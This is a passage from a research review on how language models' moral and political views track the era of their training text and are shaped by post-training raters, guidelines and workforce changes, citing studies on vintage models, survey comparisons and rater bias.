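*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a vintage model's moral views. The test turned eight questions from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of public attitudes, into unfinished sentences. For instance, a 1936 question about married women working became a sentence about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both, with a blank for the verdict. Both talkie and GPT-5.5 completed each sentence 25 times with a judgement and a reason.

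The two models usually gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12 subjects, which included contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations and women in high political office. In the answers that Yakura and colleagues selected as typical, talkie defended the death penalty on the grounds that no punishment for murder could be too severe, and predicted that interracial marriages would fail for lack of harmony. Its answers were split on euthanasia and on hitting a child who misbehaves.

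The figure of ten out of 12 overstates how far moral views in general have moved, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects and, for the General Social Survey, favoured questions on which public opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 preliminary answers, so the researchers required it to pick one. It also differs from talkie in size, training method, company rules and the age of its training text. Yakura and colleagues suggest putting the same sentences to talkie's modern twin, which would remove several of these differences.

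It is also unclear how well talkie represents the opinions of its own time. On five of the eight Gallup questions, its usual answer agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll. Picking sides at random would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some of the disagreement may come from changes in opinion after 1930. The written record is another source of error, because educated people with access to publishers wrote most of what libraries kept.

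In the main part of the study, 240 people in the United States and Britain each chatted with one of the two models. Many of those who used talkie asked about women, race and homosexuality, and often pointed out that its answers supported equality in general but were harsh about particular groups. If this pattern is general, much of the difference between old and new text may be in which people a principle covers rather than in the principle itself. A questionnaire limited to broad principles would then miss most of the change.

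Evidence from other languages is more anecdotal. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese, gives a similar warning about gender, ethnicity and social rank. Neither warning gives the frequency of such statements, so neither can be used to estimate the size of the change.

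### How the present gets back in

A vintage model may have learned from text written after its cutoff, which researchers call leakage. Old books often reach digital libraries with modern introductions, footnotes and catalogue notes, and some modern books are labelled with the wrong date. The vintage model talkie can name the American president of 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and can give a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

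Kocur's audit of the Polish collection shows how hard it is to keep later text out. Among 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries, 13 were scans of modern editions, and their catalogue dates had not revealed this. Searching the text for later years produced false alarms, such as a loan agreed in 1908 with repayments until 1968. After the clean-up, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the collection probably still came from after 1918. Some of this was modern translations of older works, including 11 volumes of Proust that a Polish writer translated in the late 1930s.

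Converting scanned pages to text can also add modern material. The newest AI systems make fewer mistakes than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts, so the researchers used the older software.

Post-training is a more serious route for modern values to enter the model. No one in 1930 wrote examples of a helpful chatbot, so Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Claude was supposed to judge how well talkie followed instructions, but a judge can also favour a tone or an attitude. The last step was practice conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's feedback made talkie less true to its period, and an earlier version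 wrote in the bulleted lists common on modern websites after receiving it.

Luo and colleagues tried to block this route by controlling the vocabulary. Every answer in TypewriterLM's training examples had to consist of words from a single document written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke the rule. This keeps out modern terms but can't fully keep out modern taste, because a present-day language model still filtered the examples for quality. It could have rejected answers that expressed harsh opinions, even if they used only permitted words.

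The usual tests for leakage would not detect this. They measure how unlikely a model rates later events and whether it can recall them, but a model can know nothing about the Second World War and still have learned a modern chatbot's manners. Leakage of either kind would normally make a vintage model's views look more modern than its sources, so it is unlikely to explain the disagreements between talkie and GPT-5.5. Leakage from instruction training may not have affected them much anyway, since Yakura and colleagues describe the model that supplied talkie's judgements as having had no instruction training, unlike the version that people chatted with.

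### Models with yearly cutoffs

Vintage models show changes over a century, but drift between chatbots happens over a year or two. Several research groups have built models that could be used to study these shorter periods. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that can follow instructions. Yan and colleagues trained 12 DatedGPT models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024.

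Models trained only on text written before a given date were built for finance. Economists need them because a model trained on text about the 2008 crash will seem good at predicting it. The published tests of these models cover language skills and stock returns. No one appears to have published a test of their political or moral values.

DatedGPT is the better choice for such a test. Each ChronoGPT version continues from the previous year's model, so it may keep older values, while Yan and colleagues trained every DatedGPT model from scratch with the same design and about 100 billion tokens. The DatedGPT models are also similarly capable, with average benchmark scores between 39.4 and 41.8 in the years Yan and colleagues highlight, so a change in ability is less likely to be mistaken for a change in values.

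An ordinary questionnaire wouldn't work, because the models have only 1.3 billion parameters and do no better than guessing on a standard multiple-choice exam. A researcher could instead give them unfinished sentences like Yakura and colleagues' and compare the probabilities of approving and disapproving endings:

*approval = probability of approving endings / (probability of approving endings + probability of disapproving endings)*

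The sentences should cover some subjects on which public opinion changed a lot between 2013 and 2024 and some on which it barely changed. If approval rose equally on both, the newer models would probably just be using more positive language.

The next step is to fit a straight line through the 12 yearly scores. Suppose that random differences in training and wording typically move each model's score by 3 percentage points. The standard error of the line's slope is then

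*3 / √143 ≈ 0.25 points per year*

where 143 is the sum of the squared distances of the 12 years from their midpoint. Over the 11 years from 2013 to 2024, this comes to about 2.8 points, so a total change of 5.5 points would be two standard errors. Support for same-sex marriage, at its average pace in Gallup's polls, would rise by about 19 points in that time. The test would easily detect a model that absorbed the whole shift, but it could miss one that absorbed only a quarter of it.

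To check the assumed 3 points, the researcher would have to train several models on different samples from the same year. Training each one takes about 2,000 hours on one high-end chip, which a university can afford. The researcher would also have to examine the results for 2023 and 2024 separately, because by then the web contained more text written by chatbots.

A trend would still not show whether opinions had changed or only the mix of websites. To separate the two, the researcher could sort the pages into categories such as news, forums and shops, and train four more models:

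| | 2013 mix of sources | 2024 mix of sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Pages from the 2013 crawl** | Model A | Model B |
| **Pages from the 2024 crawl** | Model C | Model D |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of newer pages, since both have the same mix, and comparing A with B would show the effect of the mix. A crawl also saves old pages, so the researcher would need to estimate when each page was written. Otherwise, the comparison between A and C would understate the effect of the date.

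Finally, all of the models should get the same post-training. DatedGPT's own instruction examples come from each year's documents, so using them would add a second difference between the years. With one shared set of examples, the researcher could test the models before and after post-training to see how much of the difference between years remains.

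## Which year's opinions does a present-day model express?

A present-day model doesn't express the opinions of any single year. When researchers compare models with old and new opinion surveys, the newest survey fits best on average, but only by a small margin, and the models understate how much opinions have changed. One likely reason is that training text spans decades and includes many copies of older material. It also has little about the last few months before the training cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years afterwards.

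### Stated and effective cutoffs

Anthropic publishes two dates for its models. The training data cutoff is the end of the period the training text covers, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*. In a spring 2026 version of *Models overview*, the dates were five months apart for two of the three models listed and identical for the third. Some developers publish no date. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) found no documented cutoff for one of the Qwen3 models.

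For some sources, even the earlier date may be years too late. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model fits best. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and identified the month whose text each model gave the highest probability.

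The training data of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models fitted the versions from mid-2019 best. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in that data were versions from before 2023, because web crawls keep picking up old copies. Tools for removing duplicates missed many copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia text from other sites.

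The stated and effective dates matched for models trained on the Pile, whose developers had deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. A developer can therefore make a model fit a chosen date better by repeating text from that date.

Cheng and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they measured the wording of articles, not opinions. But copying could affect opinions in the same way. An essay from 2012 that 50 websites have reprinted may influence a model more than a new essay that appears once.

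### Measuring the distance between a model and a survey

*ChronoCulture* compares models' estimates of public opinion with survey answers from different years. It uses 408 questions that the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme asked repeatedly in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, estimated what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer. Each prompt named an older year, a newer year or no year.

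To compare two sets of percentages, the study uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into the other. For evenly spaced answers, the formula is

*distance = sum of the gaps between cumulative shares / (number of possible answers − 1)*

A cumulative share is the percentage of people who chose a given answer or any answer before it. The result ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 when everyone has moved from one end of the scale to the other. The table shows this calculation for a question asked in Bangladesh about whether army rule is a good way to govern.

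| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 points |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 points |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 points |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to 75.6 points, or 0.756, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.25. This is a very large change by the study's standards, but comparing only the most common answer in each year would not have shown it, because that answer was "very bad" both times.

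With no year in the prompt, the newest survey was the closest match in 46% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. This is weak evidence that models favor older opinions, because some questions had four or five survey years to choose from. For Llama 3.3, the study compared the results with picking a year at random. The newest survey was closest 55% of the time where there were two survey years, against 50% by chance, and 36% of the time where there were three or more, against 31% by chance.

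Llama's estimates leaned slightly towards the newest survey. The lean is hard to detect because opinions usually changed by less than the model's error, so chance often determines which survey is closer to the estimate. The older and newer surveys were less than 0.10 apart in 79% of comparisons. Where only two surveys were available, Llama's estimate was typically 0.08 from the nearer one.

Naming a year in the prompt helped in 20% to 44% of cases and hurt about as often. Half of the time, GPT-4o gave the same estimate with and without the newer year. But for opinions that had changed a great deal, naming the older year brought all six models closer to the older survey, by about 0.03 to 0.05. The models therefore have some information about past opinions, but a date in the prompt usually isn't enough to make them use it.

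*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found a similar problem when models simulated answers to a yearly survey of computer security staff. The simulated answers were consistent but insensitive to the year, and they matched the real answers poorly in every year.

### How much cultural change do models capture?

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, looked at whole countries instead of single questions. They used ten indicators from the World Values Survey to place each country on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to concern with tolerance, participation and quality of life ("self-expression"). They then had four models estimate the same survey answers. Of the 40 countries, 36 had moved measurably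 between about 1999 and 2023.

| Model | Countries for which the newest survey was closest | Average lag behind the newest survey | Share of change captured, ten countries with a clear direction | Share of change captured, all 36 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years | 45% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years | 58% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 57% | 4.5 years | 56% | 82% |
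| Qwen3.6-Plus | about 57% | 4.7 years | 68% | 90% |

The first two columns of results come from prompts that named a country but no year. The lag probably overstates how dated the models are. A model can't match a survey newer than the latest one, so errors in its estimates can only increase the lag. If a model matched surveys at random, the newest would be closest for about 30% of countries, and the average lag would be about 1.2 surveys. Claude's lag was 0.97 surveys, which is hard to distinguish statistically from random matching. Gemini's was 0.67, a clearer sign that it leans towards recent opinion.

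A simple lag doesn't explain the errors on the two axes either. Most countries had been moving towards secular and self-expression values, so a lagging model would place them too far from both. Claude, GPT and Gemini did place countries slightly too far towards tradition, but Claude, GPT and Qwen placed them too far towards self-expression, ahead of the newest survey.

The last two columns come from prompts that named both the country and the year. The models moved 83% to 92% of countries in roughly the right direction (within 90 degrees of the real movement on the map). In the ten countries with a clear direction, they captured only about half to two-thirds of the change. Across all 36 countries, the share captured is higher, and the shortfall for Gemini and Qwen is not statistically significant, but this group includes countries whose paths were short or winding, where random errors in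 the estimates could be mistaken for real movement.

The models' estimates may largely reflect a general story that societies become more secular and tolerant. To test this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the order of each model's estimated changes, so that its estimate for 2005 to 2012 might be compared with the actual change from 2012 to 2017. If the estimates reflected when a country had changed, shuffling should have made them match the actual changes less closely. Only Gemini's match got worse in every version of the test, and Qwen's never did. *ChronoCulture* found that accuracy also varied by subject. Where opinions had changed substantially, models got the direction right 94% of the time on family questions but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality.

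### An older picture of Japan

These studies asked models to estimate public opinion, but a model could describe the opinions of 1999 perfectly and still give advice based on today's. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested advice directly in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or put a career before parents' wishes. The prompts covered users from ten countries, and two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

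On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people's answers in the newest World Values Survey. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have learned an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented.

That explanation is plausible, but the study used only one wave of the survey, so it can't show that the advice fits an earlier Japan better. Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries. If a model gave much the same advice everywhere, it would tend to look too individualist in Nigeria and too group-oriented in Japan, even if outdated stereotypes played no part. Comparing the advice with Japanese answers from the 1990s and 2000s would help separate the two explanations.

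### Why one study found the newest survey closest

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found a more reassuring result. They compared models' answers to 75 questions with three waves of the World Values Survey, from 2005 to 2022, and the answers matched the newest wave best. Their measure of fit was also based on the Wasserstein distance, but other parts of the method differed.

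| | Liu and colleagues | *ChronoCulture* | Daryani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country named in the prompt | no | yes | yes |
| Countries compared | 5 to 8 per model | 72 | 36 |
| Unit matched to a survey year | average over all questions and countries | one question in one country | one country |
| Result for the newest survey | best fit | closest in 46–48% of cases | best fit on average, closest for 36–57% of countries |

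Averaging explains much of the apparent conflict. Suppose the newest survey fits a model better than an older one by 0.05 on two questions and worse by 0.01 on three others. The newest survey is closer on only 40% of the questions, but its average fit is better by 0.014. Daryani and colleagues found both results in the same data. The newest survey had the best average fit for every model, but for two of the four models an older one was closest in most countries.

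The choice of countries probably matters too. Liu and colleagues kept only countries whose answers in the newest wave a model already matched well, which favours that wave. Most were wealthy, such as Australia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. A model with generally liberal views would match such countries better as they became more liberal, even if its views were not tied to any particular year. The prompt named no country, so each model gave one set of answers for all of them.

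These differences could explain all of the disagreement, though no one has tested this by applying all three methods to the same models and countries. The results are compatible with a weak tendency towards recent opinion and large errors on individual questions.

### What a lag would do to a fashion

If models learn something like an average of many years of opinion, a short fashion should affect them less than it affects people. Suppose that support for a policy is normally 40%, rises to 60% for three years and then falls back. A model that reflects the average of 15 years of evenly spread text, including those three, would put support at

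*(12 × 40% + 3 × 60%) / 15 = 44%*

It would show only a fifth of the rise. But the same calculation applies to a lasting change that began three years before the cutoff. Averaging slows the model's response to moral progress and fashion equally, because it doesn't take into account whether people had good reasons to change their minds.

People also don't write the same amount every year. If they wrote three times as much about the policy in each of the three years of the fashion, those years would count as nine, and the model's figure would rise to 49%. With new vocabulary, there is even less older text to dilute later usage, because nearly all the text that uses "Latinx", or "critical race theory" in its broader sense, dates from after those terms caught on.

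A model may also fail to reflect the end of a fashion. Daryani and colleagues tested four models on six countries where values had moved one way and then turned back. The models reproduced the turn, with at least half of the real movement, in only four of the 24 cases. Those reversals took many years, so the result may not apply to short fashions, but it suggests that models are better at continuing a trend than at reproducing its reversal.

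Post-training could reduce the lag, because present-day raters bring present-day opinions. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the newest survey fitted best, along with the growth of social media text, but they tested neither explanation. Researchers could test the first by asking an open model the same undated survey questions before and after post-training. If raters are responsible, the model's answers should be closer to the newest survey after post-training. In that case, a passing opinion that raters share could reach the model almost undiluted by older views, because raters' judgements come from a much shorter period than the pretraining text.

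## How much do raters and their guidelines shape the result?

Raters are an obvious way for recent opinion to influence a new model. Experiments suggest that raters can change a model's values, but mainly when they choose between answers that take different positions. The example answers that a model learns to imitate before anyone rates its answers often have a larger effect.

### Example answers

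*Value Drifts* is the most detailed study of how values change during post-training. Bhatia and colleagues repeatedly tested four small models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from PRISM, a dataset of prompts by people in 75 countries.

The models answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 25,000 answers and matched GPT-4o 93% of the time, so the results don't depend much on the choice of judge.

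The models took on the stance of the example answers they were trained on. WildChat made models more neutral, and 72% of its examples on these topics were neutral. Alpaca made them more supportive, and 67% of its examples were supportive. Both datasets were created to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals or close to it, and 38% gave a balanced answer. A new model version trained on such examples could score closer to the political centre without getting better at presenting both sides.

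These results are weak evidence about the influence of people who write example answers, because language models wrote nearly all of the answers in both datasets. Alpaca's creators started with 175 examples written by people and used an older OpenAI model to generate the rest. If a company hires people to write its examples, their opinions could have a similar effect, but Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this.

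### Why ratings often add little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on two public sets of preference data, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. HH-RLHF contains people's judgements of which answer was more helpful or less harmful. In UltraFeedback, a language model did the rating. They used three training algorithms:

- PPO is the standard method with a separate reward model, plus a penalty for moving the chat model too far from its starting point.
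- DPO does without a reward model. It makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model.
- SimPO also does without a reward model, but it ignores the starting model and mostly stops once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of a supportive answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
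|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. That is fair for some, but the largest exceeds the 0.15 that Alpaca added to one model's support for immigration. Neutral answers became less likely in all nine cases, by 0.05 to 0.24. UltraFeedback rewards helpfulness, so the training may have discouraged the models from refusing to answer. They would then have taken more positions even if the rater had no preference between them.

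Ratings have a limited effect on values when both answers in a pair take the same side. Reward models typically assume that

*probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

Suppose two answers both support immigration. The first is clearer and earns 3 points for quality, and the second earns 2. If raters also give each answer *s* points for supporting immigration, the difference is (3 + *s*) − (2 + *s*) = 1. Raters should prefer the first answer 73% of the time whatever the value of *s*, so their choices don't show how much they like the stance. If the second answer opposed immigration and earned no points for that, the difference would be 1 + *s*, and the reward model could learn *s* from their choices.

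To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts. For each prompt, a larger Qwen model wrote one answer in favour of a position and one against it. The researchers marked every supportive answer as preferred in one version of the data and every opposing answer in another.

When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO didn't change it. When the opposing answers were preferred, PPO lowered support by only 0.02. DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, probably because the model had seldom opposed immigration beforehand. Earlier example answers can therefore limit the effect of later ratings.

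The algorithms' settings matter too. PPO changed the model more when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model. They also trained DPO at 20 times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO, which may explain part of DPO's larger effect. So two companies could collect identical ratings and still produce models that express different values.

It is unclear how well these results apply to leading commercial models, which are much larger. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and others, which reports that example answers also drive the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

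### Training on feedback from different groups

The most direct way to measure the influence of raters is to train identical models on feedback from different people. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) did this with pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned from the same questions and candidate answers, but one received feedback mostly from Democrats and the other mostly from Republicans. The researchers then tested them on 160 new survey questions where the parties' supporters differ widely.

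The copies gave different answers in all three model families, and the gap grew when the feedback had a stronger influence on training. Some of the disagreement could be chance, because two training runs on identical data can also produce different answers, and the researchers didn't train pairs of models on the same mix of feedback. But chance doesn't explain why the copies differed in the expected political direction across runs.

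The effects are smaller when the raters judge something less political. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on liberal feedback showed slightly more emotional awareness than those trained on conservative feedback (a pooled effect of 0.049), and models trained on women's feedback were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's (0.035). The effects were limited to the quality being rated. For example, liberal ratings of emotional awareness had no detectable effect on toxicity.

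### Do raters' backgrounds predict their judgements?

Changing the raters can affect a model only if the new raters judge answers differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, an early study of toxic language, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 online posts and found large differences between participants. More conservative participants were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.44). So were those who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, and this correlation was stronger (−0.57).

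Conservatives were more lenient on some posts, but they gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English and to posts with swearing. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and their beliefs about racism and hate speech again predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts. Sap and colleagues did not report an association between political leaning and ratings of those posts.

A more recent study, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), had 100 people rate the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower scores. Those who used social media often or had experienced more online toxicity gave higher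 ones.

Liberals were therefore stricter than conservatives about racist posts in 2021 and more lenient about chatbot requests in 2026. The two studies asked about different things, so this doesn't mean that liberals changed their minds. A developer can't predict the effect of a more liberal group of raters without knowing what they will judge.

In *PluriHarms*, the raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Even the 2.3% is uncertain, because only 100 people supplied the 15,000 ratings and the analysis did not adjust for each person's general tendency to score high or low. This probably makes the effects of politics and education look more statistically certain than they are.

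A small difference between groups can still affect a model, since collecting more ratings from the same mix of people doesn't remove it. But the effect of changing the mix may be modest. Suppose that conservatives rate requests 5 points higher than liberals on average. If a company's raters went from 30% conservative and 70% liberal to an even split, the average rating would rise by

*5 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 1 point*

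Raters' backgrounds seem to matter even less for everyday personal dilemmas. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) recruited 550 raters and had ten of them judge each of 2,262 situations. In one, a manager who fears layoffs must decide whether to admit it to an anxious team. People chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled option at consistent rates across age groups, genders and nationalities.

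Age groups differed most on empathy. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, and older groups 41% to 42%. But a group's average over hundreds of dilemmas can hide disagreements about individual ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues also drew most of their raters from the United States and Britain and didn't compare them by politics. Their result is good evidence that replacing raters wouldn't much change advice about office life, but it doesn't cover subjects such as immigration.

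### Ratings without a settled opinion

Differences between groups matter less if many ratings don't express a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common, drawing on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no real opinion and to have answered because someone asked.

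Some raters may also form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Others have firm preferences but read the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking the same rater again wouldn't reveal these different readings, because each rater would apply their own consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and *PluriHarms*. In 20% of cases where a PRISM rater scored nearly identical exchanges more than once, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In *PluriHarms*, one person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

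Such extreme cases are unusual. On three pairs of *PluriHarms* prompts with the same meaning, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Many ratings therefore seem to reflect a fairly stable judgement, even on borderline requests.

The inconsistency affects the overall results because the less consistent half of the *PluriHarms* raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in scores may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly every dangerous request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say nobody yet knows whether removing these raters would produce a better model.

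Politics, personality and demographic background explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company can't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person. If raters have no settled view, the wording of their instructions could strongly influence their choices. That week's news might influence them too, which would be one way for a short-lived fashion to enter the data.

Working conditions could also shift ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress may change what raters reward, for example if the same workers also review disturbing material. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and has no data on it yet. If stress affected most raters in the same way, averaging their ratings wouldn't remove the effect. Public datasets seldom record raters' workload, breaks or earlier tasks, so outsiders can't check the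 hypothesis with existing data.

### Changes to the guidelines

New guidelines can change the work of every rater at once. In September 2025, Politico compared two versions of the guidelines for raters who evaluate Apple's AI models. About 200 of these raters worked in Barcelona for the contractor Transperfect, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*. The first version applied from 2024 to early 2025, and Apple issued the second in March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office.

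| Subject | Earlier guidelines | March 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | harmful, described as including "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" | section removed |
| Systemic racism | mentioned | mention removed |
| Discrimination | harmful | harmful |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion policies | not on the list of sensitive topics | on the list |
| Vaccines, elections and Gaza | not on the list | on the list |
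| Gun control and LGBTQ+ rights | on the list | on the list |
| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

Both versions of the guidelines discussed a user who asks why Trump supporters are "so radical". MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump’s nonsense* (2025) reports that the older version called this a possible example of discrimination based on political affiliation. The newer one told raters to examine the word "radical" closely because it "may be perceived as inflammatory or judgmental". The advice became more detailed, but both versions treated the wording as a problem. 9to5Mac reports that the new guidelines didn't change how the model should behave in relation to Trump.

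Apple said that claims it had shifted its approach or policy were "completely false" and that it regularly updates the topics it uses for evaluation. Transperfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also called the claims false. He said that his company had received more than 70 updates over the past year and that none had changed the policy. AppleInsider points out that both companies denied a change in "policy" but did not deny that the guidelines had changed.

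The denials and Politico's comparison could both be accurate if Apple kept its general principles but changed its detailed instructions. The detailed instructions matter more for drift because raters apply them to individual answers. Under the new version, a rater might prefer an answer that sets out the arguments for and against diversity programmes to one that just endorses the programmes. But the documents don't show that Apple's models changed. Showing that would require comparing the models' answers from before and after March 2025, and the coverage doesn't describe such a comparison.

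Raters at xAI had more openly political instructions. In February 2025, Business Insider described internal documents for these raters, whom xAI calls "AI tutors". The company told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*. It also told them that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but should avoid claiming both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had instructions to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

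These reports describe one set of instructions, so they don't show whether xAI had changed them. It is also hard to tell how much the instructions affected Grok, because the company can steer the chatbot separately through its system prompt, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The New York Times' experiment with dated prompts suggests that much of Grok's rightward move in mid-2025 came from the system prompt. Still, a rater who follows these instructions will reject some answers because of their political content. The resulting preference pairs would have the difference in values that Bhatia and colleagues found lacking in public preference data.

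### Changes in the workforce

Seven months after Business Insider's report, xAI shrank its largest team. On September 12, 2025, it laid off at least 500 people who worked on training data for Grok, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. This was about a third of the 1,500-person team, Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports. In an internal email quoted in Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, the company said it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". It planned to increase its number of specialists tenfold, in fields such as science, medicine and finance.

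The new specialists probably have more formal education than the people they replaced. In *PluriHarms*, more educated raters gave lower harm scores, so the change could have made Grok slightly more permissive. But specialists may spend their time on medical or financial answers and rarely see a political question. The effect would then depend more on who took over the generalists' work, which isn't in the reports.

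The layoffs came between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, so they are another possible reason for the change in Grok's answers about abortion.

AI feedback is also increasingly common, according to Ghafouri and colleagues. It avoids the turnover of human raters, since a company can keep using the same AI judge for as long as it likes. But the new model may inherit the judge's values, and the company still has to write the judge's instructions.

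### Raters from different years

No published study appears to have compared the effects of raters from different years on the same model. The experiment with Democratic and Republican feedback comes closest, but the parties can differ far more than public opinion changes between two model releases.

Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans prefer an answer that supports some policy. In a group of raters that is 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, 66% would prefer it. If those shares were reversed, 34% would, a gap of 32 points. Even American support for same-sex marriage rose by only about 3.4 points every two years. At that rate, replacing a group of raters with a similar group two years later would change the ratings about a tenth as much as replacing the mostly Democratic group with the mostly Republican one.

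Combining ratings by majority vote can enlarge a small change in raters' opinions. Reward models often learn from the majority's choice. If five people rate each pair, and the share of raters who favour the supportive answer rises from 48% to 52%, that answer will win a majority in 54% of pairs instead of 46%. A 4-point change in opinion thus becomes a change of nearly 8 points in the training data. This happens only when opinion is closely divided and several people rate each pair.

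Changes to the guidelines could easily have a larger effect than two years of changing opinion. If a developer tells raters to reject any answer that takes a side on abortion, the preferred answers can change completely within a week, even if no rater's opinion does. Companies often change their guidelines and raters at the same time, and they seldom publish details about either.

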